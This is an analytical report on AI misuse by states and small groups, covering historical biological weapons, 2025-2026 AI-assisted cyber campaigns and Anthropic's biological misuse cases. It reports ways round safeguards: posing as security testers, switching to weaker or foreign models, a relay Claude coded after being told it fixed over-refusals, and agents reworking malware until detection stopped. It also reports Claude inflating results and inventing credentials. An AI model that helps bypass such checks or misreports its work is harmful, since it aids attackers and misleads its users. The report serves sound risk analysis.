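Few terrorist groups have acquired or used biological weapons. Carus could substantiate 27 of 54 alleged terrorist cases. In eight of those, the group apparently acquired an agent. Five groups used one or tried to, and only the Rajneeshees are known to have made anyone ill.

The Rajneeshees, though, wanted to make people in The Dalles too sick to vote in an election, so the lack of deaths was not a failure and is little evidence of what a more murderous group could have done. Carus found that at least two terrorist groups, Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E., clearly wanted to kill large numbers of people. R.I.S.E. was a small group that hoped to wipe out most of humanity and start again. The evidence that non-state groups cannot kill on a large scale therefore comes from very few serious attempts.

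Aum Shinrikyo is the most informative case. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is based on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, owned about two dozen properties and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks.

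Between 1990 and 1993, Aum tried to spread biological agents near two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, among other places. These attempts caused no known human casualties, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never had a harmful strain of either agent it tried to use. He also considers the failure "over determined", since Aum would probably have failed at a later stage even with a harmful strain.

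The police did not stop Aum's biological program. After neighbours complained of a smell in 1993, officers took samples from around one of its buildings, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack two years later. The sect caused many of its own setbacks. After three of its leaders were arrested over a land purchase in 1990, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the sect's engineering failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

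But Aum had the same leaders when it made sarin, which killed people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig attributed the difference to the kind of skill involved. He said a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, while biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Aum's head of biological weapons had done doctoral work on viruses and lacked that feel for bacteria.

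Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers from Aum's failure, despite its money, staff and motivation, that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably harder than many people claim. Bleek answers that Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group may be more competent.

Japan's army program gives Rosenau some support, though one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations. The program had thousands of staff, aircraft, prisoners to experiment on and no police to fear, yet Tsuneishi considers even its raid on Ningbo a military failure. Four months after that raid, the program's leader, Ishii Shiro, reported that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". After the losses in Zhejiang, the army's general staff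 lost all confidence in biological weapons.

Ishii's program continued until the end of the war despite such failures. This ability to persist is one advantage states have that doesn't depend on technical skill. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures, but it had only about five years before police arrested its leaders.

The criminals who succeeded mostly targeted one or two people. In every case where someone fell ill, Carus found that the perpetrator had at least basic scientific or medical training. That is roughly the background Anthropic describes in its threshold for known weapons. Without AI, people with this background killed ten others in a century. A developer that guards against novices is therefore trying to prevent a large increase in a historically very small number of deaths, and the case for doing so depends on how much a model would raise that number.

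### How far the record predicts the future

The shares depend on a few very large events. The First World War accounts for 77% of the chemical deaths in the table, and Japan's program accounts for at least 98% of the biological ones. The same table compiled in 1913 would have shown almost no deaths from gas and given no reason to expect 88,500 within five years.

Some of the most capable programs have caused no known battlefield deaths. Carus writes in his history that the United States and the Soviet Union ran the largest and most advanced biological weapons programs ever organised, but that known uses of biological weapons during the Cold War were no more sophisticated than German sabotage in the First World War. Neither country is known to have made a mass attack with its biological weapons, although allegations about the Korean War persist. In the Second World War, the major powers also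 held huge stocks of poison gas but did not use them against each other in Europe.

Deterrence probably works much of the time, and defenders of excluding states can cite this restraint as evidence. But the death toll doesn't reflect weapons that governments hold and haven't used, so it is a poor measure of what they could do. The Soviet program, for example, was huge, but its best-documented victims are the 66 people killed by an accident.

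Decades without an attack are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. In the invented example used earlier, states carried out a successful attack about once a century. At that rate, there would still be a 45% chance of no successful attack in eighty years. The record since 1945 isn't enough to distinguish this rate from one ten times lower.

Interest in biological weapons has not reliably predicted deaths either. In Carus's survey, 19 of the 27 confirmed terrorist cases date from the 1990s, and he thought it increasingly likely that some group would become able to cause massive casualties. In the 25 years since, the deadliest known non-state biological attack has been the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Carus called bioterrorism a "low probability, potentially high consequence event", and a record this short can test only the claim of low probability. Current forecasts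 rely mostly on other evidence.

The largest gap concerns pandemics, because nobody is known to have caused one by deliberately releasing an agent. The outbreak at Ningbo was plague, which can spread between people, but a quarantine slowed it and it ended within about five weeks. The World Health Organization's model of a biological attack on a city of a million people, which Carus reproduces, estimates at most 95,000 deaths, and no such attack has ever happened. By contrast, Righetti's estimate for lone attackers covers people who try to start an epidemic, and its upper range reaches hundreds of thousands of deaths a year.

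A single pandemic could reverse the historical shares. If a small group released an agent that killed a million people, the state share of all biological deaths would fall from 99.7% to 0.5% on the lowest estimate of deaths in China, and to 34% on the highest. If a government released it, the share would stay above 99%, but the death toll would still far exceed any on record.

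## What states have done with commercial models in cyber operations

Since September 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike have all reported hackers with apparent government links using AI to attack other people's networks. Nearly all of these attacks were espionage, and criminals were using the same tools, often against more victims. The reports are direct evidence on whether a state would use a commercial AI model. The chemical and biological record can't provide such evidence, because governments killed with gas and disease long before these models existed.

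### The main state campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't include the evidence for that. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, describes the attacker more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

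Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made up data, such as login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything it reported.

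The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the hackers handed to Claude, not uplift, because a state group with enough staff could have done the same work by hand. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, which didn't require a state's resources. The length of the attack eventually exposed them.

A Russian group gained more from using Claude over the following year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, calls the group GTG-20006. Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

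Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and arms companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations and took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group used AI at every stage, and its human operators stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows, though Anthropic gives no percentage. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until the product no longer did. Defenders had relied on such detections to make spying slower and harder.

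On 21 October 2026, Microsoft reported a much broader campaign, which it attributed to Storm-0940, a group active since 2021 that it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group's main aim is data theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). It had attacked hundreds of organisations since September, including ConnectWise, which makes software for managing IT systems. The group used its access there to target ConnectWise's customers and try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud.

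The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) points out that the news site CyberScoop described Storm-0940 as using its AI tool "to reach" more than 2,250 tenants, while Microsoft's own post describes attempts to sign in. Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", in several cases in under three hours. It did not say how many organizations were affected. ConnectWise agreed that a China-aligned group was probably responsible, but it relied partly on intelligence from Microsoft, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. ConnectWise took several cloud services offline and found no sign that the attackers had compromised its customers' backup archives.

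Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) lists Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi among the models it can connect to. The campaign is good evidence that state-aligned hackers use AI, but the press coverage of Microsoft's findings doesn't name the model Storm-0940 chose, so the campaign isn't evidence that any particular developer's safeguards failed.

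In less than a fortnight from 17 October, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA ran a similar campaign, using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American semiconductor and defence firms. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the campaign ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person directed the agents in Mandarin. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had got in and started work at nine of the organisations.

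| Group | Link to a state | Model | Work automated | Targets | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese, state-sponsored (Anthropic); "likely" Chinese (MITRE) | Claude | 80 to 90% of tactical work | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Consistent with a known Russian state group (Anthropic) | Claude | Part of every stage, no figure | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone software, identity records |
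| Storm-0940 | Aligned with the Chinese state (Microsoft) | Not named | No figure | Hundreds of organisations; sign-in attempts on over 2,250 tenants | Lasting access at "many" organisations |
| VAPOR PANDA | China-linked (CrowdStrike) | Mainly DeepSeek | No figure; a person in control | Over 200 organisations | Activity inside nine |

Companies count targets differently, so their numbers aren't comparable. Even within one report, Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations as targets of GTG-20006 and separately mentions that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies.

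Anthropic's safety papers discussed state attackers mainly as groups that might steal the model's weights. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 used the model without stealing its weights. These cases don't refute the ASL-3 claims about misuse, which concerned CBRN weapons. But they show that a developer can't leave states out of a misuse safety argument on the grounds that a government would never risk using a foreign company's model when that company can monitor its use.

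### Google's reports of September and November 2026

Google can see more than the misuse of its own Gemini models because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes its findings every few months in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The September edition describes state hackers as still experimenting. A Chinese-linked espionage group tried to design an automated attack system with Gemini, and Google shut down the group's access while it was still trying to build the system. Another Chinese-linked espionage group asked Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex for attack code and help with phishing messages.

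According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), a suspected criminal had gone further, using a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in less than six hours. Google had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported the first hackers to find and exploit software flaws "without a human in the loop", automating at least part of an attack. Their AI agents used newly released security updates to build working attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes Russian comments on the server and an apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, but no link to a government. In the same edition, Google reported that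 a Chinese-linked group was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage.

An earlier first also involved a criminal. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that a cybercriminal used a zero-day exploit that Larsen's team at Google believed was developed with AI. These firsts don't prove that criminals are ahead of states. The November discovery, for instance, depended on a server its operator had left exposed, and a well-run intelligence service makes fewer such mistakes.

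The November edition includes a suspected North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency platforms by tampering with the settings of Claude Code on victims' machines, as Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports. Because the group used the AI tool to gain access, the case provides evidence about the security of AI products but little about uplift.

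### Criminals with the same models

Anthropic's September report also covers criminals, and some of them reached far more victims than GTG-20006 did. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, used Claude to break into software providers and then take their customers' data. One affiliate took data from about 200 organisations through a single provider, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Another took data from thousands of organisations in the same way. At an airline, members of the group got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

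A single French-speaking activist, whose access to AI models was entirely stolen, used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

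If that is right, case counts by attacker class will become less reliable, because investigators have often used an attacker's skill as a clue to their class. One of Anthropic's own cases, GTG-10007, is already hard to classify because its Chinese-speaking operators might have been contractors, future contractors or ambitious students. They targeted roughly fifty organisations, looked for unknown flaws in security products and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

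Both state and criminal groups were using ARTEX within months of its release in July 2026. Google had seen several groups use it since late August, including extortion gangs, so criminals adopted it at least as early as Storm-0940. In late September, someone used ARTEX together with Claude against South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that this was a financially motivated Chinese speaker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that by late November Microsoft had named four Chinese and two North Korean groups that used it. One was Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight American telecoms companies. Microsoft added that ARTEX only automates existing attack techniques.

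IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarises what the security company Check Point learned about how people use ARTEX from databases that ten operators had left open to the internet. Most of the ten used Chinese models, and three had American models set up. Safeguards intervened only for the operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to a more permissive Chinese model. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 goals but earned the attacker nothing, partly because they sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. GTG-1002 had also automated a lot of work with little success a year earlier.

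### Why case reports can't give the state share

These reports are good evidence that particular things happened. They are poor evidence of how misuse divides between states and everyone else.

Each company sees only part of what state attackers do with AI models. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic notes that it can see only how people use Claude. A group that plans an attack with one company's model and carries it out with another's will look less capable to both. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer will see it. Incident investigators like Mandiant can supply some of the missing information, but only where a victim has noticed the break-in, and they may not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

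The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel ones it found. State spying is almost always notable, so published cases can overstate its share of misuse. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for hacking in a year, 20 of which belong to states, and then publishes the ten most striking cases, five of which involve states. States would make up 50% of the published cases but only 2% of the banned accounts.

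Detection probably biases the public record in the opposite direction from the choice of striking cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that automated attack tools "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to spot. That matters little to a gang that steals a database and leaves the same night, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for years has to stay hidden, and will either avoid such tools or use them more carefully. The state operations that become public are therefore more likely to be the noisy ones. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

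The published cases also come from models weaker than Anthropic's strongest. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and it notes that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may well explain the result, but it may also be that fewer people had access to these models, that some attackers found the weaker models good enough, or that Anthropic missed some misuse. The cases can't show what a state would gain from the strongest model, or that the model's safeguards would stop a state from misusing it.

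Some of the companies that report these incidents also sell products to defend against them. Anthropic used its report on GTG-1002 to argue that Claude is crucial for defence, and Google recommended AI-driven defence and mentioned Gemini. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to confirmed losses than to phrases like "machine speed". It doesn't suggest that the incidents are invented, since victims such as ConnectWise have confirmed some of them.

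### Sabotage in 2026

A safety argument about catastrophe is mainly concerned with attacks that destroy or disable things, and there are few recent examples of these. The clearest is from France, where hackers turned up the temperature in refrigeration systems at around 700 shops one night in mid-October 2026, spoiling food worth millions of euros. According to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and accused it of also attacking several small hydroelectric plants. Iran called the accusations baseless.

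The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reports that the unit broke into industrial control devices at water, manufacturing and transport sites in several US states in 2023 and 2024, causing minimal disruption. In November 2026, similar attacks affected supermarkets in ten more European countries, and by late that month no government had said who was responsible.

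It isn't clear that AI played any part in the French attacks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the hackers had used a Chinese model, but The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* reports no evidence for the claim. The Israeli news article *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* ("Not only missiles and drones") reports that researchers had seen possible links between the group's attack tools and servers running Claude, but that nobody had shown that the group used Claude in the attacks.

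The same article reports that the Israeli security company Claroty used AI to reproduce in 28 minutes about six months of its researchers' work on industrial refrigeration systems. Repeating a known result is easier than finding it the first time, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably save less time. But the experiment suggests that a model could supply specialised knowledge, without which an attacker can't do much with access to a freezer controller or a water pump.

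### States, ransomware and the worst cyberattacks

States carried out the most destructive cyberattacks on record, and did so before commercial language models existed. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, began in Ukraine in June 2017, spread to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. A month earlier, WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The US and British governments attribute it to North Korea.

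North Korea's WannaCry attack and Russia's NotPetya attack both spread with the help of an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, so neither country needed to develop the most valuable part of its malware. Both attacks also did damage in countries that were probably not the intended targets.

Other state hackers have prepared for sabotage without carrying it out. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water operators. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years, since before the release of ChatGPT. The hackers did this by being quiet and patient, which is the opposite of how ARTEX works. The agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, which China denies.

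States have occasionally used hidden access to computer systems to carry out attacks. Russian hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. In an article reposted by SoylentNews, Bolukbas, who used to test defences for NATO, argues that Russia and China would rather save their hidden access until it serves their own aims than use it to help Iran. If he is right, a year with few attacks is weak evidence that the danger from states is low.

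Ransomware gangs do more of the everyday damage than states do. The Record reports that in 2021 the REvil gang compromised 60 customers of the software company Kaseya and, through them, about 1,500 other businesses. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the US, disrupted pharmacies and hospitals and cost its owner about $3 billion. Anterola and colleagues likewise estimate that attackers below their top two tiers cause most of the yearly damage.

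Ransomware gangs have reason to limit the damage they do, because they need victims that can recover and pay. They also have reason to avoid attacks so harmful that a government sends its military or intelligence services after them. A state preparing for war may want the lasting damage that a gang tries to avoid. Criminals can still cause a disaster by accident, particularly with software that spreads by itself. AI agents that misjudge their own results, as those in the cryptocurrency campaign did, make such accidents more likely.

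On the public evidence, states do not dominate the misuse of AI models in cyber operations. Criminals appear in the same reports, use the same tools, started using ARTEX at least as early as states did, and have sometimes stolen data from many more organisations. States may account for more of the misuse than has been detected, since their best operators are the hardest to catch, but nobody has evidence that they account for most of it.

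However, states probably do account for most of the catastrophic cyber risk. They carried out the worst attacks so far, have spent years gaining access to critical infrastructure, and have reasons to cause damage even when it brings in no money. This is a judgement, since no cyberattack has yet been catastrophic. Even NotPetya did only about a twentieth of the financial damage needed to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

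The evidence doesn't show whether states account for most of the catastrophic risk that a model adds. In the known cases, AI let state hackers attack more targets with fewer people and rebuild their tools faster. None of them shows that a model enabled a state to disable a power grid or water system that it couldn't have disabled before. A developer that leaves states out of its cyber argument has to show that its model wouldn't help much with the few attacks that only a state is likely to attempt. The number of criminals who misuse its models doesn't justify the omission, because it concerns ordinary rather than catastrophic harm.

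## Whether states or small groups are the greater biological danger

Governments routinely hack each other because they can choose the target, deny responsibility and use what they steal. They have much less reason to release a disease, because the agents that could kill the most people are contagious and a pandemic would eventually reach the country that started it. States probably account for most of the catastrophic cyber risk, but showing the same for biology would require a separate argument.

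### What holds governments back

State hackers sometimes lose control of their software, as Russia did with NotPetya, but they can usually limit an attack to their intended networks. Nobody can recall a contagious agent after releasing it. One participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative considers a pandemic agent the least likely biological weapon for both states and terrorists. A weapon should have predictable effects and give its user an advantage, and in this forecaster's view the "risk for uncontrollable self-harm is simply too high".

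Even diseases that spread much less easily have killed people on the attacker's own side, as happened to Japan's army in Zhejiang. The Carnegie Endowment sees such technical and tactical difficulties as one reason no state is known to have used biological weapons for several decades, and why several governments voluntarily gave up their programs. These governments had been disappointed by test results and had lost faith in the weapons as a deterrent.

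Governments also fear retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks describes the threat of punishment as the traditional US way to deter states from using chemical or biological weapons. The threat works only if the victim can find out who was responsible, which is harder with a disease than with a missile. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that a natural outbreak could hide a deliberate attack. It also warns that a government could mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, and that the crisis could then turn nuclear. A state that released a disease could therefore hope to escape blame, but it could not be sure it would.

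These restraints are weaker for some small groups. Most terrorists would probably gain little from worldwide damage, as the RAND forecaster argues, because they want territory, recruits or political concessions. But R.I.S.E. wanted to wipe out most of humanity, an aim no government is known to have had, and the prospect of being harmed does not deter a lone attacker who expects to die. If someone releases a pandemic agent on purpose, a small group or an individual is therefore a more plausible culprit than a state.

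### How a state program could still cause a catastrophe

A government can avoid most of the harm to its own population by choosing an agent that does not spread from person to person. Righetti cites a 1993 US congressional estimate that an aerial anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Such an attack could kill as many people as some pandemics without spreading to the attacker's own population. Righetti thinks that only a group with at least moderate resources could carry it out, which rules out lone wolves but not states.

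States have also found limited uses for biological weapons, similar to how they use cyberattacks. The War on the Rocks article reports that the countries that kept programs after the Cold War focused on assassination and sabotage just before a conflict, with ports and airbases among the possible targets. In the 1970s, the government of Rhodesia killed hundreds of African nationalists through its chemical and biological program. Attacks on this scale are far from catastrophic, but they give a government a reason to keep its laboratories and staff.

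A large program can also stay hidden for decades. The Soviet Union continued its program after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Biopreparat, one part of it, employed thousands of researchers. Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the program's overall purpose. Outsiders looking for scientists with hostile intentions would have found very few.

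Neither the risk of self-harm nor the threat of retaliation prevents accidents. The leak at Sverdlovsk killed people near the plant, but the outbreak ended there because anthrax does not spread between people. A contagious agent might keep spreading after a leak. Righetti lists the influenza that appeared in Russia in 1977 as a possible example of an accidental release, though its origin remains uncertain. The risk of accidents depends more on how many laboratories work with dangerous agents than on what their governments intend, and a government that would never start a pandemic on purpose can still run such a laboratory badly.

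But state programs have differed greatly. Righetti reports estimates of $35 billion for the Soviet biological program, $80 million for Iraq's and $30 million for South Africa's. The cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Most state programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon, so the fear of a large, secret and competent program rests mainly on one or two historical cases.

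### The five biological cases in Anthropic's report

The September 2026 report that described the Russian hacking group also covers five cases of biological research. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Subject | User | Route to Claude | What the safeguards did |
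|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Virologists with a state grant, for work at a military institute | A platform that disguised its location and used a service that keeps no records | Blocked the grant application but not later editing |
| Bird flu | One researcher at a credible institution | Rented US servers and an anonymous email address | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
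| Orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox | A scientist seeking a grant for a state-associated laboratory | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Let the work through |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported program | An account used from a region Anthropic does not serve | Let most of the work through |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national program | An account used from a region Anthropic does not serve | Let most of the work through |

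The chikungunya case involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. Investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in regions where Anthropic offers no service. Customers disliked Claude's refusals, so the platform's developer built a way to send sensitive questions to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

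Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit its results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged these models' help mainly clerical. The scientist working on orthopoxviruses used Opus 5, a much stronger model. In about an hour, it drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers did not block this work, partly because the application was about weakening a virus.

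Anthropic concludes from the chikungunya and bird flu cases that its classifiers robustly protect the subjects they were built for. That is a fair claim about individual requests to its stronger models. But blocking a request did not stop either research effort, because the group in one case could use a competitor's model and the researcher in the other could use an older version of Claude.

The classifiers let most of the work on venoms and toxins through by design. Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these researchers were trained scientists designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. In these two cases, safeguards built against the attackers that the safety argument covers gave little protection against possible attackers of the kind it leaves out.

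### Weapons work or ordinary science

Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programs under President Obama, reviewed the report before its release. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes him as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons and that the United States must deny their researchers access to such models.

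Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and says it is not asserting that they intended harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

The published evidence supports Anthropic's caution better than Weber's conclusion. The researchers hid their location, but any scientist in a region where Claude is not offered has to do that to use it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If Weber is right that three countries run weapons programs, some of their scientists may well use Claude, but that does not show which users they are.

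Two signs of concealment are harder to explain away. The virologists planned to do the chikungunya work at a military institute, although the application presented the researchers as civilians. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. Still, a laboratory may have other reasons for secrecy, such as competition or ordinary military rules.

Weber and Anthropic could also both be right, because they are talking about different people. Biopreparat's scientists mostly had no hostile intent, but their government was using their results to build weapons. Even if a developer read every message from such a scientist, it would not learn what the program was for.

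None of the five cases involves a terrorist group or a lone attacker. This is weak evidence of how often such people try to misuse Claude, because Anthropic chose the examples and searched specifically for activity linked to states. The cases do show that scientists in state-linked programs will go to considerable trouble to use commercial models. Even if all of these scientists are doing honest research, the bird flu work could lead to an accident, a risk Anthropic mentions.

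### What novices gain and what they still lack

A government can hire virologists, but a small group has to learn what it does not know. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio said there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a question and trying to find the pieces oneself, probably without success.

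Righetti cites a 2024 assessment that put novices' chance of obtaining a pandemic agent at 0 to 5% and highly skilled individuals' chance at 55 to 75%. A model could multiply the novices' chance by ten, but it can't double the skilled individuals' chance because that is already above 50%. As in the invented example, the attacker with the smaller relative gain can still account for more of the added risk.

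Novices also lack more than knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do hands-on lab work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

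Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models helped a little with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and more of the AI group than the internet group reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is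 easier to learn by watching someone do it.

With four people succeeding in one group and five in the other, the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

Participants in the trial had some advantages over an attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything in secret, and did not have to combine the steps into a complete project. But they could work only four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks, while an attacker could continue for years.

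The trial's greatest limitation is the age of its models. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. Developers have released several stronger generations since then. The trial is therefore good evidence that novices could not do much with the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about what they could do with those of late 2026.

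Newer trials have not filled this gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. They did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. The developer chose a novice attacker partly to provide "the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders". This practical reason for testing novices does not show that they pose most of the risk.

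### Forecasts that include or leave out states

Researchers have no pandemic attack to learn from, so they have asked experts and superforecasters for probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants did not expect a model to do so before 2030, but the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

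After the trial by Hong and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reported a second survey by the same institute. Before the results came out, the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who retook the survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

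| Forecast | Event | Chance a year without the assumed AI help | Chance a year with it | Are states counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | Not separately |
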